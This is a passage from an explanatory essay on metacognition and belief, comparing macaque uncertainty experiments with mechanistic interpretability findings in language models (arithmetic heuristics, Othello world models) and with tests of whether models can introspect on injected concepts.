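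Delayed feedback makes associative learning harder, but does not necessarily prevent it. If the small model credits each response in a block of four trials with the block's average outcome, the other three trials add the same amount, on average, to the value of either response. Declining therefore still has a higher value than answering when a box looks like density 3, but the difference is 0.075 instead of 0.3. Learning would be slower and more erratic, but it would lead to the same choices.

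Testing the animal with new stimuli is a better control. *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, by Langland-Hassan, discusses a task in which a macaque has to touch the longest of nine lines. The macaque could appear to monitor its uncertainty by following the rule "touch the longest line if it is much longer than the rest, and otherwise touch the other key". That rule is useless for a memory test, so Kornell, Son and Terrace gave trained macaques new kinds of problem. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes one in which the macaques saw six pictures, tried to pick out one of the six from a set of nine, and then bet on their answer. A high bet brought a large reward or nothing, and a low bet always brought a small reward. The macaques bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Templer and Hampton (2011) found in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence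 for memory awareness* that macaques also carried the decline response over to new memory tests.

The small model would fail these tests because it has no stored values for pictures or lines, but a different associative learner might pass. Brown, Templer and Hampton (2016), in *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*, distinguish public cues, such as the length of a line, from an animal's private cognitive states. An animal might have learned to decline whenever two answers seemed about equally attractive, a cue that would be available in any test. It might also have learned to decline when it noticed itself wavering. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that an animal can feel its own wavering and others can see it as a movement. Transfer to new stimuli is therefore strong evidence against a learned response to particular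 public cues, but weak evidence against one to private cues.

When the answers and the opt-out button appear together, an animal may press the button merely because no answer attracts it strongly (Ferrigno et al., 2019). Hampton's design avoids this problem because his macaques chose whether to take the test before any answers appeared on the screen. The blank trials also ruled out the delay as the cue for declining.

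The learning rule in the small model can still reproduce this result if its input is the strength of the animal's memory. Suppose the test has four pictures. With no memory of the first picture, the animal is right a quarter of the time, so taking the test has a value of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and declining is better. With a strong memory, it is right 90 per cent of the time, so the value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and it should take the test. Hampton's experiment is therefore much better evidence of what the macaques were responding to than of how they learned to respond to it. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive, and that some of their metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

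Experiments that interfere with the animal can reveal more about its internal organisation. Smith's group had Murph and another macaque, Lou, do the sparse-dense task while holding something else in memory. They report that this disrupted declining but not the "sparse" and "dense" answers. The small model does not predict this difference, because it treats declining as one more response with a stored value. Subias and colleagues describe studies in which monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, could know something but act as if they did not. The impairment separated their memory or perception from their judgements about it. This is some evidence for two levels of processing, which matters to a mainstream functionalist. An associative theorist could answer that the cue for declining is just stored elsewhere.

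### Carruthers on risk and difficulty

Peter Carruthers, who thinks that people learn about their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, denies that these animals are metacognitive. But he also rejects conditioning as the explanation, writing with J. Brendan Ritchie that the work as a whole "cannot be explained in low-level associationist terms". Subias and colleagues attribute to him and his co-authors the view that the animal judges how risky an action is, or feels anxious about it, and acts on that judgement or feeling. On this view, the animal is uncertain but does not represent itself as uncertain.

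For example, Murph might lean weakly towards thinking that a box is sparse. He wants food and dislikes timeouts, so neither answer appeals to him, and he skips. All of these states are about the box, the food and the timeout rather than Murph's own mind.

Langland-Hassan discusses a similar proposal by the psychologist Josef Perner, that a macaque may decline a trial because it judges the trial to be difficult. Difficulty depends on who is attempting the trial, but the judgement need not be about the macaque's own mind. Whether a room feels hot also depends on who is in it, yet "this room is hot" is a judgement about the room. Perner's proposal can also account for transfer, since any new test may be difficult. Langland-Hassan doubts that the experiments rule it out. He suggests that judging difficulty could nevertheless be one component of human metacognition, because a person with the concept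 of knowledge can follow the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer".

Langland-Hassan also warns against defining metacognition too broadly. If it required only that one process check and adjust another, swatting a fly would be metacognitive, because the brain compares predicted with actual movements while the arm swings. The supervisor that engineers added to build B would also qualify under that definition.

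Carruthers denies that the macaques have metacognition, but he attributes to them weak and strong beliefs that combine with desires, which is more than build B of the pump monitor has. Someone who accepts his explanation has a reason to deny that the supervisor monitors its own mind, but no reason to think that the macaques lack cognition.

### Morgan's canon

Many critics of animal metacognition rely on Morgan's canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894. It is a principle against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one could account for it. Researchers often count association as lower than metacognition, so they accept an associative explanation whenever one fits.

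Smith and colleagues raise two objections to preferring associative explanations in their 2015 article. First, these explanations are not always simpler. When experimenters excluded one cue, critics proposed another, such as a history of reward, the time taken to respond or the animal's wavering. A single ability to detect uncertainty would explain performance on all the tasks. Second, people and macaques are related and produce nearly identical curves, so it is needlessly complicated to explain the human curve by metacognition and the macaque curve by association.

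The similar curves cited in the second objection are also a reason to explain people's behaviour by association, and the experiments on human memory found that people's confidence does depend heavily on cues. Subias and colleagues therefore question whether we should automatically rule out metacognition in an animal because it uses external cues. They add that macaques, like people, are prone to metacognitive illusions, in which indirect cues such as the similarity of the test pictures lead them to overestimate or underestimate how well they have done. An animal that monitored its memory roughly as we do might make those mistakes, although an ideal monitor would not.

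The psychologist Cecilia Heyes criticises both researchers who treat association as the only way animals can think about the world and those who write as if animals did not learn by association at all. She argues that associative learning is so widespread, in people as well as animals, that researchers should always consider it, but that, like any other hypothesis, they should accept it only if there is evidence for it. *What can associative learning do for planning?* describes a simulated learner that could come to value a state because of what usually followed it. The learner reproduced the main patterns in studies of planning by orangutans, bonobos and ravens, so associative learning is worth considering as an explanation of their behaviour. One could conclude that these animals do not plan, or that associative learning is one way to plan.

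The philosopher Cameron Buckner doubts that psychologists can rely on the contrast between cognition and "mere association" as heavily as they do. Some recent models of learning meet the usual criteria for both, so ruling out association cannot be the test for cognition. He proposes treating cognition as a cluster of capacities for flexible behaviour that tend to occur together, which leaves open whether associative learning produces them. He also warns against comparing animals with an idealised person who reasons without relying on cues. That standard would be unrealistic, since Koriat's students were confident about the questions that misled them.

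### From how a rule was learned to what it does

Most functionalists ignore a state's history, so they have little reason to care whether an animal learned its decline response by association. Even Dretske, who does consider history, counts learning from rewards in a state's favour. The useful questions are whether the state carries over to new problems, whether it can lead to different actions, and whether it works properly with the animal's other states when the stakes change.

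The small model adapts poorly when the stakes change. If the penalty for a wrong answer suddenly rises from 1 to 8, answering when a box looks like density 2 is worth only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the animal should decline. But the model's stored value is still 0.8, and it keeps answering until it makes a mistake. That mistake lowers the value to −0.08, and the model starts to decline boxes that look like density 2. It has learned nothing about boxes that look like density 4, so it has to make a second heavily penalized mistake there. An animal that stored its chance of being right separately from the penalty for being wrong could learn the new penalty from one mistake and apply it to both kinds of box. The changed-cost test found the same difference between builds B and C.

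Experiments in which animals can look for missing information come closer to this test. In the tubes task, an ape has to find food in one of several tubes and may bend down to look inside before choosing. Subias and colleagues report that when looking took more effort, apes looked much less often if they had seen where the food went, but kept looking if they had not. Their looking therefore depended on both what they knew and how much effort it took to find out. But with better food at stake, they also looked more often when they didn't need to, perhaps because they enjoyed looking at the food.

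The evidence from wild monkeys is more mixed. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, nine monkeys looked for information in a way that suggested metacognition. When looking took more effort, five tended to look less if the answer was obvious but kept looking if it was not, and the difference was statistically significant for three. Higher stakes also affected three monkeys in a way that a simple associative account did not predict. Some of the other monkeys may have had too few trials to show an effect.

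Build B's present supervisor would not transfer to other systems, because counting to three works only for a device with three sensors. Engineers could let it learn to treat B's output as unreliable whenever B's sum was close to the threshold. That cue is private to B in the sense that it is not a reading from the pump, and it would also work with a similar rule that monitored a fan or a motor. The supervisor would then have learned by association to respond to something like B's uncertainty, as the macaques may have learned to respond to their own.

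But it could still respond only by taking the readings again. Experiments have shown macaques declining a test, betting on an answer and looking for more information, and some individuals take account of the downsides of looking. If a single state of uncertainty produces all these responses, it is a much better candidate for metacognition than the supervisor's cue. Most experiments test one response at a time, though, so a macaque could instead have a separate learned heuristic for each. Subias and colleagues suggest making animals switch between tasks within a session, which would help show whether they have one flexible strategy or several specialised ones.

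## What is found inside trained networks

Experimenters have to infer most of a macaque's internal organisation from its behaviour. With an artificial network, they can record every internal state, change one of them and run the same case again. The results matter little to an input-output functionalist, but a mainstream functionalist needs them. A language model is far too small to store an answer for every input, so it must produce its answers some other way, and researchers have begun to find out how.

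### How a language model does sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer simple arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, which reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). This model treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer in one go, without writing out any steps.

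The model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and thousands of simple units, which respond to patterns in the information at one position. After the last layer, every possible next token has a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Nikankin and colleagues used a method called activation patching to find the parts that matter for arithmetic:

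1. They ran a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of every part.
2. They ran "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activity of one part with what they had recorded.
3. They measured how far the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose.
4. They repeated this for each part and averaged the effect over many sums.

If *p* is a probability before the replacement and *p\** the same probability afterwards, the effect is

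½ [ (*p\**(38) − *p*(38)) / *p*(38) + (*p*(158) − *p\**(158)) / *p\**(158) ].

A replacement that doubled the probability of 38 and halved that of 158 would have an effect of ½(1 + 1) = 1.

Only a few attention heads mattered, and each of them copied a number or the operator to the position of the equals sign. Units in the second half of the layers then built up the answer at that position. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of every other part with its average over all the sums. The model kept 96 per cent of its score for the right answer, where 0 is its score with every part averaged. When they tested units individually, about 200 in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the sums right.

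One unit in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, which a rough comparison of the two numbers is enough to detect. When active, it raises the scores of the answers in that range, so it favours 158 over 258 but does little to favour 158 over 159. Other units respond to only one of the numbers, for example when it is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

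No single unit works out the answer, but the model adds the units' contributions together. Suppose, to simplify, that three units respond to 226 − 68. One adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 120 to 165, and the third to every answer that ends in 8. Only 158 gets all three points. Because the model converts scores to probabilities exponentially, a lead of one point makes 158 about 2.7 times as probable as 168, and a lead of five points would make it about 148 times as probable.

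Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 important units for each operation to at least one heuristic. A match required only 60 per cent overlap between the sums that activated a unit and the sums that fitted the heuristic, so some units fit their labels loosely. The researchers got stronger evidence by switching units off. Switching off all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it fitted by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off units for several heuristics that fitted the same sum.

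On average, more heuristic units fitted the sums the model got wrong than the sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But on the sums it got wrong, the units together gave the right answer a slightly smaller boost. The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, at several stages of training. Heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage tested, so there was no sign that they had replaced a more general method.

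Build B of the pump monitor works much the same way, but it compares a single total with a threshold, whereas Llama3-8B compares the totals for many possible answers.

These are old and fairly small models by the standards of 2026. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that later models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer. We cannot infer how those models construct a proof from how Llama3-8B subtracts. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that a model might do arithmetic differently if it reads numbers one digit at a time.

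### A network that found a general method

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a network that learned a general procedure. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained this small, one-layer network in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13. The training data contained correct sums but no rules.

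The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This happened only when the researchers penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over many stored cases.

The method treats each number as a rotation. A full turn of 360 degrees stands for 113, so 55 is a turn of about 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of about 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, and 41.4 degrees stands for 13. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles α and β using the formulas

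cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Nanda and colleagues switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that it first memorised its training examples, then developed the general method alongside those memories, and finally lost the memories. Its sudden improvement on new sums came in the last stage. For part of its training, the network therefore had both memorised examples and a procedure that made them unnecessary.

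Nikankin and colleagues doubt that results from small, specialised networks apply to large language models. They accept that these models use related wave-like features when they add, but think these features are only part of a larger mixture.

Using a general procedure does not bring the small network much closer to having beliefs. Like a pocket calculator, it answers one kind of question and does nothing further with the answer. If the network's use of trigonometry is not enough for us to say it has beliefs, we need a better reason than the use of heuristics to deny that Llama3-8B has them.

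### The board inside an Othello network

The game of Othello is a better test of whether a network keeps track of something outside itself. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change sides. A disc can change sides many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

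*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. The game has far too many possible sequences to memorise. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network still predicted legal moves when the researchers withheld from training every game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of the possible games.

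To find out whether the network represented the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a classifier trained to read a fact, such as the colour of the disc on a square, from a network's internal activity. Linear probes, which only weigh and add activities, had error rates above 20 per cent when telling black, white and empty squares apart. More complex probes got the error rate down to 1.7 per cent, but a complex probe might compute part of the answer itself. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues instead used linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these read the board with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

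The network also uses this information. When researchers changed the internal state for a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. A probe alone could not have shown this, because activity can correlate with the board without affecting the output.

It is less clear how the network computes the state of the board in the first place. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a unit that earlier researchers found in one of the network's first layers. If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This heuristic cannot always be right, because the move on A4 traps nothing along that row if D4 is empty. Since the network's final predictions are over 99 per cent accurate, other parts of the network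 must usually correct such mistakes.

Singh and colleagues searched for short rules of this kind automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a series of at most four questions about the board and the last move, and checked how well it predicted the unit's activity. In the layer with the clearest rules, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced units with the trees that described them, but removing those units seriously harmed its performance.

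More selective tests had a smaller effect. Singh and colleagues removed the units that detected one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76 per cent where a different pattern did. The rules therefore matter, but the network evidently has other ways of reaching the same prediction. Singh and colleagues also cite mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow short rules. "Many local rules" therefore describes much of the network but not all of it.

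Other work suggests that the original result was not limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise holds that a network trained only on moves can learn a hidden model of the rules and the board. These results are compatible with the finding about local rules if a collection of heuristics can produce a model.

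### Telling a model from a collection of heuristics

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a criterion that makes this possible. Let *w* be the state of the world, *α*(*w*) the network's input and *f*₁ the calculation that turns the input into some internal state. The internal state contains a world model if there are two simple functions, *g* and *φ*, such that

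*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*).

In Othello, *w* is the game, *α*(*w*) is the list of moves, *f*₁ is the first few layers, *g* is a linear probe and *φ*(*w*) is the position on the board. The equation means that reading the position from the network gives the same result as looking at the board. Both functions have to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated *g* could compute the position from almost anything that preserved the list of moves.

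Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not read it directly from the input. Otherwise the model was already in the data rather than produced by the network. Like earlier researchers, they also test whether changing an internal state changes the output. They do not infer a world model from accurate prediction alone. A table of move sequences could predict every position in noughts and crosses, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that the table had a model of the game.

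Neither build B nor build C of the pump monitor has a learned world model by this standard. C estimates that a failure is more likely than not when a weighted sum of heat, vibration and maintenance is high enough. A linear probe could produce the same estimate from the three input wires without looking inside C. C came closer than B to having a belief because it kept its estimate of failure separate from the cost of a false alarm. To have a world model, C would need internal states for things its sensors do not report directly, such as worn metal or lack of grease.

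The criterion concerns what a network represents, regardless of how it arrives at the representation, so a world model can consist of many heuristics, as the Othello network's apparently does. Li and colleagues also leave aside whether a network can simulate the effects of actions, and their equation does not require the network to use its model for more than one task.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested something closer to this last requirement. They trained a network to predict the paths of orbiting bodies, which it did well, and then adapted it to other physics problems. The network did not apply Newton's laws to these problems, and behaved as if it had learned separate heuristics for each task. The Othello probes could still be correct, since a network could represent the state of its domain accurately and be unable to use that representation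 for anything new. But a world model in the full sense has to support other tasks, and a probe for one task does not test that.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding, each building on the one before, instead of using a single test.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found an internal feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature helps cause talk of the bridge rather than merely accompanying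 it.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, while others change with events, such as which player holds a square in Othello. *Principled understanding* replaces a list of facts with a rule that generates them. The main example is the network that learned to add by rotation.

Networks with higher-grade mechanisms can still use simpler methods. Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler heuristics were then good enough. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanism performs a particular task, rather than whether a model as a whole understands. This is sensible, because a model that subtracts by heuristics may still accurately track who said what in a story.

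Build B is hard to classify, but on Beckmann and Queloz's account it probably does not understand anything about pumps. Its rule covers all eight combinations of readings without storing any of them, which looks a little like principled understanding. However, each grade of understanding builds on the ones below it, and B has nothing that connects the different ways a failing bearing can appear, since its warning state responds to only one combination of three readings. If more varied cues all led to the same internal state, B would have the beginnings of a concept.

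### Can heuristics fill the role of a belief together?

Under functionalist definitions, a state with the right causes and effects can count as a belief even if fifty crude rules produce it rather than one tidy mechanism.

The Othello network's record that the opponent owns D4 has several of these features, whereas B's sum of 4 has one cause and one effect. Many different sequences of moves can produce the record, through different rules, and a later move can reverse it. It also combines with the records for other squares, because a move's legality depends on a whole line of discs. The same record can therefore count in favour of one move and against another.

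In Llama3-8B, many arithmetic heuristics contribute to the score for 158, and a probe can read the answer from the later layers before the model produces it. But these experiments don't show that the state favouring 158 does anything except lead to the output "158". In this respect, it is closer to B's sum than to the record for D4, even though Llama3-8B is far larger than the Othello network.

The Othello network has nothing like a desire. It always predicts legal moves, so we cannot see how it would use its record of the board if it had a different goal. The counterpart of the changed-cost test would be to make it choose moves that lose as many discs as possible. Engineers would have to retrain it, but they could perhaps retrain only the later layers and leave alone the ones that work out the board. If so, the network would be somewhere between B and C. Like C, it would have a representation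 of the facts that could serve another purpose, but unlike C with its cost formula, it would have no state of its own that determined the purpose.

The network does not reason its way to its record for D4, but that alone does not rule out the record being a belief. People form many beliefs about the positions of objects through perception, and they could not state the rules their visual systems follow. The record's limited use gives a mainstream functionalist better grounds for doubt than its origin does. The record plays part of the role of a belief in a very small domain, but it lacks goals and further uses. Replacing the network's heuristics with a neat algorithm for flipping discs would not add them.

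### "It only uses heuristics, so it has no mind"

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two general strategies for arguing that language models have no minds. Both strategies appear in the debate about heuristics, although neither has to appeal to heuristics.

The *robustness strategy* is to treat a system's failures as evidence that it lacks some ability. A system with the ability should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If a system fails on some of these tasks, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Heuristics are a rival explanation, because we would expect them to work on familiar cases and break down on others.

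Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think it is harder to apply than it looks. A failure may have nothing to do with the ability in question. Language models used to miscount the *r*s in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Other mistakes have human counterparts. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with a riddle whose usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, giving that answer even when the riddle says the mother is dead.

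What a failed false-belief test shows about a model depends on why the model failed. Keller and Eisenmann report that the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a standard test so that a misleadingly labelled bag was transparent. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, still predicted that the label would mislead a person looking at the bag. Other researchers found in 2025 that many such errors disappeared when the text stated what someone can see through a transparent bag. In those cases, the models had apparently missed a fact about transparent bags rather than failed to keep track of beliefs.

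Accounts of belief also differ in how much they require of a system. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe, and some theorists include this discomfort in their account of belief. Others would say that a chess computer has beliefs. Whether a failure counts against a system depends on which account is right, and observing the failure doesn't settle that.

The robustness strategy works fairly well for build B. B keeps sounding the alarm when false alarms become too expensive, and its score stays the same when bearings get worse. The best explanation of these failures is how B is organised. B has no wire carrying information about costs or bearings, which could make its failures like the miscounted letters, but even with a wire for costs it would still have no separate estimate of failure. We would have to examine a language model's organisation before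 we could say the same of it.

The *etiological strategy* appeals to causes, either in a system's training or in how it produces a particular output. One version holds that we do not need beliefs to explain what a model writes, because the model only predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the non-mental one is better. Explanations in terms of neurons do not normally compete with explanations in terms of beliefs, so the critic has to say why machines are different. "It predicts the next token" is also a poor explanation, because it fits whatever the model writes and so cannot be used to predict any particular output.

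This second complaint has less force against the evidence about heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues could tell from an arithmetic problem which units mattered for solving it. That is much more informative than saying that the model predicts tokens. But even an informative account of a mechanism need not compete with an explanation in terms of beliefs. In the Othello network, the local rules help explain how the network forms its record of the board, and that record helps explain its moves.

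In Build B, by contrast, the sum already predicts every alarm and has no other use, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. The superfluity argument therefore succeeds against B, but only because B is so simple. The argument does not depend on the word "heuristic", and it would also apply to the network that adds by rotation.

Another version of the strategy is to argue that a system's history rules out mental states altogether. In a well-known 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender and others held that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network may learn to represent many things in the course of predicting text, and that it is hard to prove it has not. The Othello network supports their reply, since it was trained only on lists of moves and still came to represent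 a board. Keller and Eisenmann similarly argue that people who dismiss AI cognition because the training objective is simple misunderstand what optimisation can produce.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither strategy is decisive and propose *modest inflationism*. On this view, people's readiness to attribute mental states to language models is evidence that the models have them, though further findings can overturn it. They are willing to attribute beliefs and desires, which can be understood in undemanding terms, but are much more cautious about consciousness. Their example of an undemanding account is Fodor's, which requires only an internal state with a content and the causal role of a belief. They call such a state an "F-belief" and hold that it would be genuinely mental even if human beliefs turned out to involve more.

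B probably lacks even an F-belief. Its warning state may have content, but it does not play most of the role of a belief, and hardly anyone would say that the monitor has a point of view. Modest inflationism would imply the same about a pump monitor that used a perfect algorithm in the same limited way.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take a bolder view in *Going Whole Hog*, a 2025 book manuscript, arguing that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, while remaining neutral about consciousness. They start from what the models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from the mechanism. They then rely on ordinary connections between mental states. Someone who answers a question normally knows something, and someone who knows something believes it. They consider it a fallacy to dismiss a system as "just" its mechanism, and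 they present their case as an argument from evidence rather than an application of functionalism.

A mainstream functionalist will worry that Block's table machine also answers questions. Cappelen and Dever could reply that no such machine exists, and that behaviour can be good evidence of a mind without guaranteeing one. That is reasonable, but finding an unsuitable mechanism inside the system should then override the behavioural evidence, and someone has to decide which mechanisms are unsuitable.

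Cappelen and Dever's argument has very little to start from in B's case, because B does not answer questions or make suggestions. One could say that B warns people, and someone who gives a warning normally believes there is something to warn about. But it may be only the engineers who are warning the operators, using the alarm to do so. For this reason, Cappelen and Dever could deny that B has a belief, but they could not deny it on the grounds that B just adds up weights.

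*Six misconceptions about large language models* is more sceptical and separates competence at a task from agency. It accepts that language models are highly competent at many tasks and rejects the slogan that they understand nothing. But it argues that they can be competent without human-like minds, and warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. On this view, B is competent at detecting failing bearings, but calling it an agent with beliefs would only cause confusion.

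The warning about style is sound, and it applies to anyone who credits a chatbot with beliefs because it is polite, but it has less bearing on evidence from inside a network. Researchers found a representation of the board in the Othello network by reading and changing its internal states. The network writes no prose, so its writing style could not have influenced them.

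## Tests of self-monitoring in language models

Researchers can read a network's internal states with probes, but this doesn't show that the network can report on them itself. Several groups have tested whether language models can do so since 2025. As in the dispute about macaques, they disagree about whether a report depends on the state it describes or only on a cue that usually accompanies that state.

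Suppose engineers attach two devices to build B of the pump monitor, each meant to display B's current sum. The *state reader* is wired to B and reads the sum. The *input reader* is wired to the three sensors and has learned which sum goes with which readings. Both display the right number in all eight cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching B at work. But if an engineer adds 4 to B's sum while the pump is cool and still, the sum rises from 0 to 4 and B sounds the alarm. The state reader then displays 4, while the input reader still displays 0.

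### When a self-report counts as introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for saying that a model is aware of one of its internal states:

1. *Accuracy.* The model's description of the state must be true.
2. *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
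3. *Internality.* This dependence must not run through text the model has already written. A model that notices it keeps mentioning bread has learned only what any reader could learn.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register something about the state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", it may write "I am thinking about love" merely because of that tendency.

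The input reader is accurate on ordinary days but fails the grounding condition. The state reader meets the grounding condition but arguably fails the fourth condition, because it only turns a sum into a display. Lindsey accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet the fourth condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for a model's report to count as introspection. The first is *privileged access*, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not account for. The second is *second-order computation*, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Depending on internal states is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on them, including tasks that nobody calls introspection,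 such as classifying a film review as favourable.

This notion is demanding, and Singh and colleagues do not claim that everyone shares it. If Carruthers is right that people learn about their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, human self-knowledge may not meet it either.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment changes a model's internal state directly and asks the model whether it notices:

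1. Record the model's activity at one layer when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the vector to the model's activity at that layer while it processes the question and answers. On control trials, add nothing.

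Another model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the tested model could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, along with variants trained to avoid refusing requests. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they provide little evidence about more recent models.

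These rates make a positive report much more informative than a denial. If half of all trials were injections, a model that detected 20 per cent of them and raised no false alarms would be right whenever it reported one, but 44 per cent of its denials would be wrong. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

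Lindsey tested whether injections simply made the model more likely to answer yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. Yes answers did not increase. Random vectors were also harder to detect. The model reported detecting them on only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much stronger.

Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked, the model usually said the answer had been an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the answer if he had injected the vector for bread while it read the sentence. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The conversation up to that question was the same in each case,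 so a rule based only on the text could not explain the difference.

### Labels that the text gives away

Other researchers have tested self-reports without changing the model's state. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave language models everyday statements, some of which described moral wrongs. They measured the models' internal activity along a chosen direction and labelled each statement by whether the result was high or low. The models then saw some labelled statements in a new prompt and had to label others. The models did better than chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their own activity.

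Singh and colleagues point out that the labels may follow the meaning of the statements. If most statements labelled "high" describe something wrong, a model can succeed by identifying which ones do. To break this link, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to choose the direction. The new direction still measured something in the network, but it no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

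Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which gave a model prompts containing false claims that contradicted what it had learned. For example, a prompt might say that the capital of France is Rome when the model had learned that it is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the model's internal states favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh's team trained simple classifiers on the same task, giving them only the network's initial representations of two names from the prompt.

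| Accuracy in predicting the level | Llama-3-70B, true answer | Llama-3-70B, false answer | Gemma-3-27B, true answer | Gemma-3-27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

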